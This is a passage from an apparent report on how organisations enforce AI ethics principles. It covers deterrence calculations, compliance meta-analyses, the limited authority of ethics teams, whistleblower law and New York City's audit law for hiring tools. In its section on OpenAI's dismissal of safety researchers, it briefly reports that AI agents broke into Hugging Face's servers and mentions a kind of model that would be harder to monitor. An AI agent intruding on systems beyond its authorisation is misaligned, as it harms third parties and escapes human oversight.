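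Only three of Kelley's participants, each from a different organisation, said that their employer was measuring adherence to its AI principles. Five others were interested in doing so. The executive at one Singapore organisation received quarterly figures on how many people had taken the training, how many AI projects were going through a self-assessment, and the outcomes of those assessments. The outcomes are the most useful of these for enforcement, because an unbroken run of approvals would mean either that the teams are unusually careful or that the assessment never stops a project.

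Organisations also need to know how many AI systems they have to work out what share have been assessed. If teams have completed the self-assessment for 90 systems, the completion rate is 90% at a bank with 100 systems and 45% at a bank with 200. About half of the participants considered a complete inventory of AI projects important, but only about a quarter of the organisations appeared to have one. Another quarter were working on one. A system missing from the inventory is unlikely to be audited, so teams with unlisted systems may face the least risk of detection.

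Audits have probably become more common since these interviews, though they were still a minority practice in the 2025 Australian survey.

### When skipping a review pays

Deterrence theory, which researchers took from the study of crime, treats breaking a rule as a choice between a gain and a possible penalty. In its simplest form, skipping a review pays if

G > p × F,

where G is the gain from skipping it, p is the chance of getting caught and punished, and F is the penalty. The product p × F is the expected penalty, meaning the average cost over many such decisions.

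Suppose an analyst values the time saved by skipping the fairness review at two days' pay, and the penalty is as bad as losing 20 days' pay. The table shows how the result changes with the chance of punishment and the size of the penalty.

| Chance of punishment | Penalty (days' pay) | Expected penalty | Average result of skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 1 | Gains 1 day's pay |
| 10% | 20 | 2 | Breaks even |
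| 20% | 20 | 4 | Loses 2 days' pay |
| 5% | 50 | 2.5 | Loses half a day's pay |

The bank can therefore deter the analyst by raising the penalty above 40 days' pay if the chance of punishment is 5%, or by raising the chance above 10% if the penalty is 20 days' pay.

Punishing the analyst takes several steps, and the bank may be overlooking the weakest one. If reviewers check 40% of releases, notice and report the missing comparison in 80% of those, and the manager imposes the penalty in a quarter of reported cases, the chance of punishment is 8% (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.25). The expected penalty is then 1.6 days' pay, so the analyst still gains by skipping the comparison. Checking every release would raise the chance to 20%. Imposing the penalty in every reported case would raise it to 32%, even if reviewers still checked only 40% of releases.

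Very large penalties may also make managers less willing to act. *When does the chance of getting caught matter?* reports five experiments on how people judge crimes. Participants recommended harsher punishments for harm to property when the offender was less likely to be caught, but the increase was smaller than economic models prescribe. The chance of capture made no difference for bodily harm. Managers may judge a colleague who skipped a review differently from someone who committed a crime. But if the bank doubled the penalty and its managers imposed it half as often, the expected penalty would stay the same.

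Blocking a launch, by contrast, can remove the gain from skipping a step. If the release system will not accept a model without the results of the comparison, the analyst saves no time by leaving it out. The analyst could still enter false results, but that takes more deliberate dishonesty than missing a step and leaves clearer evidence.

The formula assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the analyst knows the rule, thinks about the penalty before acting, and has a rough idea of the risk. Deterrence depends on the risk the analyst perceives, so a bank that secretly doubled its checks would not deter more analysts until they heard about it. Siponen, Soliman and Vance (2021) argue that researchers who apply deterrence theory to information security should examine its assumptions, because these may show where the theory applies and where it needs revising. The formula also leaves out conscience and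 colleagues' expectations, which would lead many analysts to do the review even without a penalty.

### Whether penalties change behaviour

Research on security policies clearly shows the importance of conscience. In *Seeing the forest and the trees*, Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy (2017) combined 25 studies of why employees comply with these policies. They grouped the possible influences into 17 categories and calculated how strongly each was related to compliance, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

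| Employee's belief or situation | Relationship with compliance |
|---|---|
| Favourable attitude to complying | 0.571 |
| Personal norms and ethics | 0.543 |
| Belief that the employer would detect a breach | 0.411 |
| Expectation of punishment | 0.325 |
| Severity of punishment | 0.111 |
| Rewards | 0.048 |

If both beliefs and compliance follow a bell curve, about 63% of employees who rated the chance of detection higher than average would also be above average in compliance, compared with 37% of the others. For severity of punishment, the figures would be only about 54% and 46%. Based on these results, a bank that can fund either more reviewers or a tougher disciplinary code, but not both, should hire the reviewers.

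All of this evidence is based on what employees said about themselves. Of the 25 studies, 21 measured whether employees intended to comply and five measured whether they already did, with one measuring both. Even existing compliance was measured with statements such as "I comply with the policy". Cram and colleagues had enough data to test whether the two measures gave different results for only two of the 17 categories, neither of which concerned punishment. The difference was large for one of them, rewards. Rewards were associated with slightly higher compliance when employees described what they already did (0.193) and with lower compliance when they described their intentions (−0.274).

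Results also depended on whether a study covered security policy in general or one particular rule, such as updating anti-virus software. The relationship between compliance and severity of punishment was 0.286 for policies in general and 0.044, close to zero, for particular rules. AI ethics guidelines work through particular rules, so a survey asking practitioners whether they follow their employer's AI principles could overstate how effective penalties are at getting them to run a fairness comparison.

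A larger meta-analysis from 2019 gives reason to doubt that detection matters much more than severity. It combined 35 studies with 10,547 observations and also included conference papers, dissertations and studies of misuse. Compliance had a relationship of 0.289 with the severity of formal penalties (95% interval 0.224 to 0.354) and 0.332 with their certainty (0.278 to 0.386), and the intervals overlap. The figure for the speed of punishment was 0.219, but only four studies had measured it. The choice of studies may explain why severity looks so much more important here than in the smaller analysis. Together, the two analyses support more frequent checks, but they do not show that the size of the penalty is unimportant.

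The 2019 analysis also found that the severity of punishment was more strongly related to behaviour when the breach was at least partly malicious, such as stealing confidential price data (0.403), than when it was not, such as failing to lock a computer (0.242). The difference was not significant for certainty of punishment. The result fits the view of Kelley's interviewees that harsh penalties are suited to malicious breaches, although the researchers classed only one study as fully malicious. It also suggests that severe penalties would do less to prevent skipped reviews and missed deadlines, which are probably far more common than sabotage.

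Certainty of punishment was much more strongly related to compliance in countries where people more readily accept differences in power (0.560) than in countries where they do not (0.291). The same system of checks might therefore have different effects in a global bank's Jakarta and Helsinki offices. The higher figure is based on only eight results, so it would be unwise to base a disciplinary policy on it.

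Neither analysis can show that penalties cause compliance, because both relied on correlations. For example, an employer that monitors its staff closely may also train them better. A bank could separate these effects by introducing extra checks for some teams later than others, and it could do the same with training.

*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), a meta-analysis by Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, found that several factors predicted unethical behaviour better than they predicted unethical intentions. This is a reason not to assume that studies of intentions exaggerate the effect of penalties. The researchers suggest that people sometimes act on an "ethical impulse" instead of calculating. A tired developer who ticks "no gap found" may not be weighing the risk of a penalty. A form that fills in the test result automatically would probably do more to prevent this than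 a longer disciplinary code.

Employees may also excuse themselves from following a rule, for example by telling themselves that everyone skips the review. Researchers call this neutralisation. *The Nexus Between Sanctions and Neutralization in Information Security* (2025), based on a survey of 246 UK employees, notes that there has been little research on how such excuses interact with penalties. The survey covered removable storage devices and unsafe links, and it too measured intentions.

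Research on business codes, including the review cited by Mittelstadt, also suggests that enforcement matters, but this evidence is less precise. Earlier studies cited by Kelley linked audits of these codes to less unethical behaviour, while the results for penalties varied.

Security research should be applied to AI ethics principles with some care, because unfairness is harder to establish than a click on a forbidden link. If staff cannot tell what counts as a breach, a penalty gives them little guidance, and whether they receive one may depend on how strict their reviewer is. The research therefore offers more support for penalising failures to meet specific requirements, such as running a specified comparison before release, than for penalising breaches of a general principle such as "fairness".

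### Whether punishment teaches people to hide mistakes

Penalties can lead people to follow a rule, but they can also lead people to hide mistakes. A bank that punishes bias in its models may find less of it because its developers have stopped reporting it. Suppose a developer discovers that a released model is biased because of their own error. If they report it, they will receive a reprimand that they consider as bad as losing five days' pay. If they hide it, there is a 10% chance that the bank will find out and fine them 20 days' pay. The expected penalty for hiding the error is therefore two days' pay, so the developer is better off not reporting it.

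The bank could deter hiding with a harsher penalty, but at a 10% chance of discovery the penalty would have to exceed 50 days' pay. Exempting honest errors is simpler. If the developer loses nothing by reporting, even the existing penalty for hiding makes reporting the better choice. The bank would still enforce its principles, because concealment would remain punishable. About half of Kelley's participants expected similar treatment for breaches without malice.

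A formal exemption may not be enough. If a report delays the next release and the developer loses a launch bonus worth four days' pay, the developer is again better off hiding the problem. The bank would have to protect the bonus as well. Developers also have to believe the promise, and seeing one colleague report an error and then miss a promotion could undo years of reassurance, even if the two events were unrelated.

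A careless developer could also abuse the exemption by claiming to have made an honest mistake, since intent is difficult to prove. The bank could instead base the exemption on what the developer did after finding the problem, for example by covering anyone who reports it within two working days. It would then only need to establish when the developer saw the result, which the logs may show. The exemption should not cover someone who keeps making the same error after being shown how to avoid it.

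It is uncertain how often punishment leads to concealment at AI companies. Both meta-analyses of security policies measured compliance, but not whether the threat of punishment made employees hide their mistakes. This gap is serious because both relied on self-reports, and an employee who conceals breaches from an employer could easily tell a researcher that they comply.

### Rules on staff's own use of AI tools

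Employers also have rules for the many employees who use AI systems at work but never build them. A bank might forbid staff to paste customers' account details into a public chatbot, or require them to check an AI-written letter before sending it. These rules are much more like information security policies than AI ethics principles are, so the research on penalties for breaking security policies applies more directly to them.

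Penalties for breaking rules on employees' use of AI are weak evidence of how a company treats the AI it builds. A bank that dismisses a call-centre worker for uploading customer records to a chatbot has enforced its confidentiality rules, but it may still release loan models that nobody has tested for bias. To interpret a report that a company punished an employee "over AI", a reader therefore needs to know which rule the employee broke and whether it was written for people who use AI or people who develop it.

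Breaches can be harder to detect when staff use AI tools than when they build AI systems, because a loan model goes through a release process and a chatbot conversation usually does not. Cambridge Network describes some employers that have no clear way to verify how staff use AI. Such employers may struggle to make the chance of punishment even 10%, the level at which the analyst in the earlier example breaks even.

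Some conduct breaks both kinds of rule. A loan officer who asks a chatbot whether to approve an application and follows its answer has probably misused a tool. The officer has also let an AI system that the bank never tested for fairness make a decision about a customer. If the bank treats this only as software misuse, it may discipline the officer but overlook the applicants whose loans the chatbot decided.

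## Who has the authority to enforce, and who can object

An employer can put someone in charge of its AI ethics principles and still leave that person unable to enforce them. Being in charge can involve three things, which an organisation can grant separately:

- responsibility, which means that the person has to answer for whether staff follow the principles;
- authority, which means that the person can require a change or stop a project without having to persuade the people who run it;
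- freedom to object, which means that the person can raise a concern without risking their pay, promotion or job.

Suppose the bank appoints a head of responsible AI, whose job description covers the fairness of every model. Releasing a model requires only the approval of the lending director, who also sets the head's annual bonus. In March the head finds the 14-point gap between men and women and asks for a month to correct the model. The director refuses and releases it. In December the director cuts the head's bonus for "slowing the business down". The head was responsible for fairness but could neither stop an unfair model nor object to it safely. If a newspaper reports the gap, the head will probably be blamed as well.

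Fixing one of these problems would not fix the other. If the release system also required the head's approval, the head could hold the model back but might still lose the bonus for it. If the chief risk officer decided the bonus instead, the head could object safely, but the director could still ignore the objection.

Most staff who build the model will never have authority over its release, so they depend on being free to object. An analyst who prepares the loan data may notice a problem months before any reviewer does.

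Managers in the Baldwin survey most often named the development team and upper management as responsible for the principles, but their answers do not show who could stop a release.

### Persuasion without authority

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a policy brief by Ali, Christin and colleagues on their 25 interviews, describes people with a lot of responsibility and very little authority. The researchers call them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to win over one product team after another. According to *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, 21 of the 25 interviewees had worked on responsible AI initiatives. Their employers had between 6,000 and several hundred thousand staff.

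The ethics workers had no power to require a review, so product teams could decline their help. Other teams asked for advice so close to launch that there was time for only a few of the necessary fixes. In some cases the ethics team asked for a delay and the manager in charge refused.

The companies' performance measures made it easier to refuse ethics recommendations than to accept them. Product teams had targets for launches, user engagement and model performance. A recommendation that might lower one of these figures needed very strong quantitative evidence, but the companies had not designed their data systems to measure fairness. At the bank, the lending director could say that a month's delay would cost £300,000 in interest, while the head of responsible AI could say only that the model would probably refuse loans to some women who would have repaid them. One interviewee told the researchers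 that "quarterly goals will get in the way" however much people want to do a good job.

Frequent reorganisations undid some of what the ethics workers had achieved. Someone who has spent a year gaining a product manager's trust has to start again when that manager moves to another team. A rule that every product needs a review would be more likely to remain in force after the move.

One ethics worker said that calling loudly for more brakes on AI development was "a risky thing to do". Ali and colleagues think the risk is greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds, whose employers expect them to speak up but give them no power to change anything.

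These accounts come mostly from the ethics workers, and product managers might describe events differently. Managers may have turned down some recommendations because the advice was vague or would have made the product worse. The brief also doesn't give the number of interviewees who described each problem.

Some companies had a more formal process, in which the product team completed an impact assessment early in development and the ethics team reviewed it. If the product was for a sensitive use, such as bail or sentencing, and might treat some groups unfairly, the ethics team stayed involved until the end. Ali told Stanford HAI that this arrangement might give ethics teams more resources and authority but could turn into a box-ticking exercise. Some interviewees also suggested bonuses for teams that make a product less biased or cancel one with a serious problem.

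### What formal reviews add

*Minimum Viable Ethics* gives more detail on what happens once a company has a formal review. Its title refers to a "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can release. Between February and July 2023, the researchers interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight US technology companies, mainly as engineers, product managers or researchers.

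At several of these companies, releases went through more than one checkpoint, and named people approved each stage. One participant recalled that when the review was still optional, ethics staff had to keep "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part. Leaders later supported making such reviews compulsory. At some companies, senior leaders read the documents closely and questioned results that looked cherry-picked. Ethics staff could insist on essential changes before a release and leave those that would take longer for a later version.

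Even so, a compulsory review did not always give reviewers authority over the result. A scientist at a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures was told that a major product would ship in three months and that "It doesn't matter what you find". Another company built a fairness measure into the system its engineers used to test product changes, but a participant said that getting people to act on it was a separate problem. Ethics workers generally had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them.

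Negotiation sometimes produced a compromise. One ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product because people might misuse them. The product team considered this function a selling point and kept it, but accepted stricter limits on other parts of the system.

Many participants did not want to make the final decision. They saw their job as giving product teams accurate information, and one argued that a model also has to be useful and affordable. That is a fair argument against giving ethics specialists an absolute veto, since they could block a product that would help many people, but a weaker one for leaving the decision to a product manager whose targets depend on the launch. At the bank, the chief risk officer could settle disputes between the lending director and the head of responsible AI, and record the reasons whenever a release goes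 ahead against the advice of the head of responsible AI.

Legal requirements were the ethics workers' most effective argument. One said a single lawyer who called something a regulatory requirement could override any amount of disagreement from executives. Others presented ethics as part of product quality, or used the extra power they had during a crisis, such as the spread of false information during an election.

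These arguments did not work for every problem. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get a fix made if it hurt the product's results and the company faced no near-term legal risk. Projects that would help only a small group of users were also hard to justify. If the bank's chatbot worked badly for the 2% of customers who speak a regional dialect, the ethics staff might have no legal or sales argument for fixing it.

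The ethics teams were also easy to cut. Several participants lost their jobs before or after their interviews. One company laid off a senior AI ethics employee and informally asked a volunteer to continue some of the work.

### More dedicated posts since 2023

The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues found that companies have created more specialist posts since these interviews. In both the 2024 survey of large organisations and the 2025 Australian survey, about a quarter of organisations had a dedicated senior post or clearly designated roles.

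Neither survey shows whether the people in these roles can stop a project. The bank's head of responsible AI would count towards both surveys' figures. Microsoft's 2022 Standard is more informative because it specifies that the Office of Responsible AI decides how to proceed in some sensitive cases. For other companies, an outsider could ask when the specialist last blocked a release and who could have overruled the decision. An answer that named the product and the date would be better evidence of authority than a job title.

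### Committees and reporting lines at financial organisations

None of the people Kelley interviewed in 2019 and 2020 said that their employer's existing ethics office managed the AI principles. About a quarter said that one person did, such as the head of analytics or an AI ethics officer. The rest described a committee, group or panel. Participants valued being able to discuss hard decisions together, and an executive in China said the panel there would also act if the principles themselves did not work.

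A committee of senior leaders can have authority that a lone specialist lacks, but only over teams that answer to it. A manager in Singapore worked in a bank's largest data science team, which could write guidelines for the small teams scattered across the bank but could "definitely not enforce" them. The manager considered this the biggest ethics risk. About half of the participants had a centralised AI team and thought it made the principles easier to adopt.

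For a malicious breach, almost all participants would have called the whistleblower line, a confidential service for reporting misconduct. They knew of no formal way to report an honest breach, but several said they would have told someone more senior, for example in compliance or model risk management. An executive in the UK pointed out that staff had channels for reporting bribery and money laundering, but no training or channel specifically for AI ethics.

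The missing route matters because unintentional breaches are probably much more common than malicious ones. Suppose an analyst at the bank discovers that the refusal letters mistakenly name the wrong factors for some customers. Calling the whistleblower line could seem like accusing a colleague of doing it deliberately. The analyst could tell their manager, but the manager may have set the deadline that caused the mistake. One of Kelley's participants thought a formal route would especially help junior staff, who might not feel comfortable approaching senior leaders.

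The bank could cheaply give analysts a way to object. An analyst could send a short form to the risk department instead of their manager, explaining what is wrong with the system rather than who is to blame, and the department would guarantee a reply within ten working days. Some financial organisations may have introduced something similar since 2020. Just under half of the participants discussed the importance of a standard procedure for AI ethics, and another quarter were creating one or hoped to.

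### The British Computer Society's survey

BCS, the professional body once known as the British Computer Society, invited all its UK members to take part in a larger survey in August 2023 and received 1,304 replies. *Living with AI and emerging technologies* reports that 19% of respondents had faced an ethical challenge in their work over the past year, 69% had not and 12% were unsure.

The report also puts the share who faced a challenge at "about a third", which is too high. That figure would be right only if everyone who was unsure had faced one. The 19% is about 248 people.

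BCS then asked how respondents' organisations had supported them in raising and managing the issue. Of those who answered, 41% had received no support and 35% had received informal support, such as a talk with their manager or colleagues. One respondent's employer listened to the concern, discussed it with customers and agreed controls with them. Another respondent wrote that the message was "received, understood....and ignored".

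Of the people who received no support, 13% said they had faced threats of dismissal or disciplinary action, or had left their roles. One employer reprimanded a respondent for raising the issue and threatened their job if they did it again.

The 13% probably represents very few people. BCS does not state how many answered the question about support. If all 248 people who had faced a challenge answered it, about 102 received no support and about 13 reported threats, discipline or leaving. If everyone who was unsure whether they had faced a challenge also answered, the numbers would be about 166 and 22. Either way, about 5% of those who answered reported these consequences. The 13% also groups people who may have chosen to resign with people whose employers threatened them.

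A respondent who reported "no support" may, for example, have been a senior engineer with enough authority to solve the problem alone, or may never have told their employer about it. The survey covered IT work in general, so some of the challenges may have had nothing to do with AI.

BCS has around 70,000 members, so only a small share replied, and people with a bad experience may have been more likely to reply. BCS also has an interest in the subject, because it recommends that everyone in a high-stakes IT role be a registered professional, and bodies such as BCS provide registration. The survey is therefore good evidence that some employers punish people who object, but poor evidence of how many do.

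### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three AI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 8 October they published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. OpenAI did not specify what each researcher had done.

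In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the researchers describe three quite different situations:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face in July. Korbak says OpenAI gave his communication with METR as the reason for his dismissal, although talking to METR was his job.
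- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models monitorable, meaning that people can still check what the models are doing and why. The letter describes Balesni as consulting managers, board members and senior executives, and removing sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruitment. According to the letter, Wang asked the IT department to remove the access when it was no longer needed, but the department failed to do so. Wang later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

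The researchers also deny leaking information to the press about a new kind of model that would be harder to monitor. They say the leak damaged their own work.

If OpenAI's account is right, this was ordinary discipline for breaking a confidentiality rule. Enforcing such a rule is legitimate, since even an outside safety evaluator does not need to see everything. But the case would not show that OpenAI enforces its AI ethics principles, because the company did not accuse the three of building or releasing an unsafe system.

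If the researchers' account is accurate, the dismissals would be a warning to anyone who works with outsiders on safety. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that they followed the rules and working norms in place at the time. They argue that if staff can lose their jobs for conduct that was normal a month earlier, everyone else has to guess what the company allows.

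Documents could help settle this disagreement. The text of the policies at the time the researchers acted would show how clear they were. Records of how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar information would show whether it applied the policies consistently. Without these documents, outsiders have only statements from the company and the three former employees, who are each defending their own actions.

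OpenAI gave a single reason for three different cases, so it could also be right about one researcher and wrong about another. Wang describes making an honest mistake and reporting it promptly. If that account is accurate and Wang was dismissed because of the email, the next employee who opens the wrong message has a strong reason not to report it.

Even a justified dismissal can discourage people from speaking up. A safety researcher who does not know which messages to METR broke the rules can reduce the risk by sending fewer. Korbak and colleagues worry that their former colleagues are already afraid to speak, but they offer no evidence of how many are. They ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The company could do this without revealing anything about the three cases, and clear rules would help it discipline people fairly in future.

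### Which staff California's SB 53 protects

Ali and colleagues recommended that companies and governments strengthen whistleblower protection so that AI ethics workers could do their jobs without fear of retaliation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful AI models, but only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

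A frontier developer may not retaliate against these employees for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

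SB 53 would not protect an analyst who reports the bank's biased loan model, because the bank does not train frontier models and unfair lending is not a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. Other employment laws might still protect the analyst. SB 53 may well have covered the three OpenAI researchers, but it does not list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures, so it might not protect the conversations with METR that Korbak believes led to his dismissal.

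## Reported compliance and verified compliance

If staff are afraid to object, their managers may hear about few problems and sincerely tell a researcher that everyone follows the AI ethics principles. Most evidence on enforcement consists of what people in organisations tell researchers. In a few cases, researchers and public auditors have looked for documents that would show whether organisations did what they had promised or what the law required. Many of these documents were missing, and their absence was harder to interpret than it might seem.

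### From "we enforce the principles" to "staff follow them"

A reader who concludes that staff follow the principles because managers say they enforce them is relying on four premises:

1. The answer is true.
2. It refers to AI ethics and not to a general policy, such as the company's security rules.
3. The practice reaches the projects in which staff build AI systems.
4. The practice changes what those staff do.

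Suppose a manager at the bank tells a researcher, "We review our models for fairness." The researcher would write down the same sentence even if the bank had stopped the reviews last year or the manager was thinking of a security review. The sentence would also be the same if the reviewers saw only 12 of the bank's 40 models, or if they saw all 40 but the lending director released every model whatever they found.

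### Whether the answer is true

A manager who says yes to a survey question about ethics guidelines makes their employer look good at no risk to themselves, because nobody will ask to see the text. Such answers may therefore reflect social desirability bias. Baldwin and colleagues asked AI researchers what they consider when writing the ethics statements in their papers, and one of the twelve who answered admitted to misstating their ethical practice: "Honestly I lie and alway repeat the same 2 sentences". Those sentences deny that the work poses any risk, and the researcher described the ethics section as an annoyance.

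This was one person out of twelve, writing about research papers rather than company practice, so the example cannot show how often managers give false answers. It does show that the existence of an ethics statement may prove little, since a count of papers with such statements would have included this researcher's.

Managers can also overstate compliance without meaning to. Someone who helped to write a guideline may assume that other people use it, even if testers at the same company have never seen it. One analyst in the Baldwin survey, asked about risk and impact assessments, replied that "another unit is responsible". A security expert described using common sense and leaving the rest to other areas. The research that Kelley cites on senior managers' rosier view is consistent with this explanation. Measuring the difference between managers' and staff's accounts would require questioning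 both groups at the same company, which isn't possible with an anonymous survey of individuals.

Paid panels add a different risk, because their members have a financial reason to claim whatever job or experience a survey requires. Some researchers screen panel members with programming questions, but Baldwin and colleagues decided against it, partly because tools like ChatGPT can answer such questions and partly because they suit only developers.

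AI tools can also write survey answers. Baldwin and colleagues removed 24 people whose answers looked AI-generated, nine from Prolific and 15 from online forums. Any AI-generated answers that remain may have inflated the counts for guidelines, training and communication, the managers' three most common written answers. A chatbot asked how a company enforces AI ethics principles would probably mention these, because so much published advice recommends them.

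Many respondents gave unflattering answers, which is the best reply to these doubts. A tester wrote that their company carries out no risk and impact assessments because it lacks the resources, and about 13% of the managers rated the integration of ethics principles into their products as ineffective. People who cared only about their employer's image would not have answered like that. The survey's anonymity also made it easier to be frank. It seems reasonable to assume that most answers are honest and some are not, and then to ask how much the dishonest or mistaken ones could matter.

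### How much misreporting could change a percentage

In the Baldwin survey, 36 of 60 managers (60%) selected ethics guidelines as something their company was implementing. Suppose that every manager whose company has guidelines said so, and that a quarter of the managers whose company has none also said yes. If t is the true share of companies with guidelines, then:

t + 0.25 × (1 − t) = 0.60

This gives t = 0.35 ÷ 0.75, or about 47%. So 28 of the 60 managers would have guidelines, and eight of the other 32 would have wrongly said they did.

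The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of false claims:

| Managers without guidelines who claim to have them | True share with guidelines |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 25% | 47% |
| 50% | 20% |

Mistakes in the other direction would mean that the true share is higher. If one in ten managers with guidelines failed to select them, perhaps because the legal department had issued them quietly, the estimate would rise from 47% to 54%.

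Nobody has measured the rate of false claims about AI ethics guidelines, so the quarter is only an assumption. A researcher could estimate the rate by asking a random sample of managers who reported having guidelines to show the text. Suppose that of 20 managers, 12 show guidelines, three admit they have none and five refuse because the text is confidential. Between 60% and 85% of the 20 claims would then be true, depending on how many of the five have guidelines.

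### Whether the answer is about AI ethics

Practitioners may answer a question about ethics truthfully but describe work that addresses a different problem. The developer who answered a question about ethics-related assessments by describing the security team's regular checks was probably telling the truth, but those checks would not reveal a biased loan model. In the same survey, twelve security experts explained how they address ethical concerns about data privacy and security. Five mentioned security protocols, and three of those five described only traditional measures such as encryption. Encryption protects loan applicants' data from theft, but it does not stop a model from wrongly rejecting them.

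A general company policy can partly implement an AI ethics principle. Most sets of principles include privacy, and a company with a good privacy procedure can refer teams to it, as Microsoft's 2022 Standard did, instead of writing a separate one for AI. An answer about security checks is therefore some evidence that a company protects data, but no evidence that it tests for fairness. Researchers could distinguish data protection from fairness testing by asking which principle the company's most recent assessment covered and what it found.

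### Whether the practice reaches the projects

A company's head office may have a real AI ethics policy that never reaches the people building the systems. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 people who work with AI at companies in Ireland and the UK, mostly in data analysis, IT and security. Ten described departments that work in isolation. Compliance teams were often cut off from the teams they were supposed to oversee, and some departments thought another department should handle AI compliance for them. Bias testing was typically informal and began because an individual was interested in it.

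The researchers recruited the 15 interviewees through their own professional networks, and a sample that small cannot represent an industry. But the interviewees' accounts are consistent with the larger surveys, which found a gap between organisations' policies and their operations.

A company can reasonably apply a practice to only some of its projects if it knows what systems it has and has ranked them by risk. A bank with 40 models, for example, might review its loan model every month and never review the model that predicts demand for canteen lunches. Most of the organisations in Kelley's study appeared to lack the complete inventory of systems needed for such a ranking.

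With an inventory, an outsider can test the claim by checking a small sample. Suppose the bank says every high-risk model has a fairness comparison on file, and an auditor picks 20 of several hundred such models at random. If one model in ten had no comparison, the auditor would still find comparisons for all 20 about 12% of the time (0.9^20). If one in five had none, the chance would be about 1%. A clean sample of 20 is therefore strong evidence against widespread neglect but weak evidence against occasional lapses. If the bank chose the 20 models itself, a clean sample would be very little evidence of compliance.

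### Whether the practice changes conduct

A team can follow an ethics practice without changing the project. A senior data analyst told McCormack and colleagues that when a team spots bias in a model, the analysts prepare several options, and senior leaders choose among them mainly by looking at their financial targets. The options usually differ in which information about people the model uses. A manager at such a company could truthfully say that it measures bias and reports it to the leadership.

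A University of Manchester study similarly suggests that many efforts to govern AI concentrate on producing policies and reports, which may be little more than box-ticking unless the organisation also changes how it develops AI (*AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI*). Lead researcher Alessia Vlasceanu thinks that more intensive training for individual engineers will not solve the problem.

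The evidence also doesn't show that these practices achieve nothing. Few of the studies that Deng and colleagues examined are controlled experiments, so researchers could seldom have detected an effect. Some reviews do change products, as when Microsoft made the safety filter on its image generator stricter. Companies may also have prevented problems that nobody will hear about.

Doubts about each premise add up. Under the earlier assumption, 28 of the 60 managers would really have guidelines. If three-quarters of those guidelines concern AI ethics, 21 managers remain. If two-thirds of these reach most projects, 14 remain, and if half of those change what teams do, seven remain. The reported 60% would fall to 12%. These fractions are invented, and higher ones would leave the figure much closer to 60%. The survey can't show which figure is nearer the truth, because the managers' answers don't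 supply any of the fractions.

### Checking employers in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 gave researchers something they could check. Since July 2023, an employer in the city that uses certain automated tools to choose among job applicants, or among staff for promotion, has had to do three things:

- have an independent auditor test the tool every year for bias by sex and race;
- publish a summary of the results on its website;
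- notify candidates that it uses the tool.

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The audits report an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most often selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8 (0.4 ÷ 0.5). Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but does not set a minimum.

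For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for these documents from 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers then verified the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything, which turned up two more audit reports. Most of the employers had hired Cornell University graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

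The team found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit report and 12 had published a notice.

It would be wrong to conclude that 95% of the employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors, including human judgement. Two employers could use identical software and only one of them would be covered. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and outsiders cannot see how it reached that decision. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which nobody outside the company can say whether a missing document is a breach. They list seven possible explanations, and only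 some of them involve breaking the law:

| Why the document may be missing | Would the employer be in breach? |
|---|---|
| It does not use an automated tool | No |
| It uses one and has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
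| It had an audit done and is keeping the results private | Yes |
| It sends the notice to candidates by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It published the document somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because the law requires a clear and conspicuous place |

Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues had no legal power to test those answers, so they had to rely on self-report for the most important question, whether the law applied. Another employer said that it uses automated tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, has chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. If so, the law changed that employer's conduct, but a job seeker would find no audit on its website, just as on the website of a company that ignored the law.

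### What the published audits can hide

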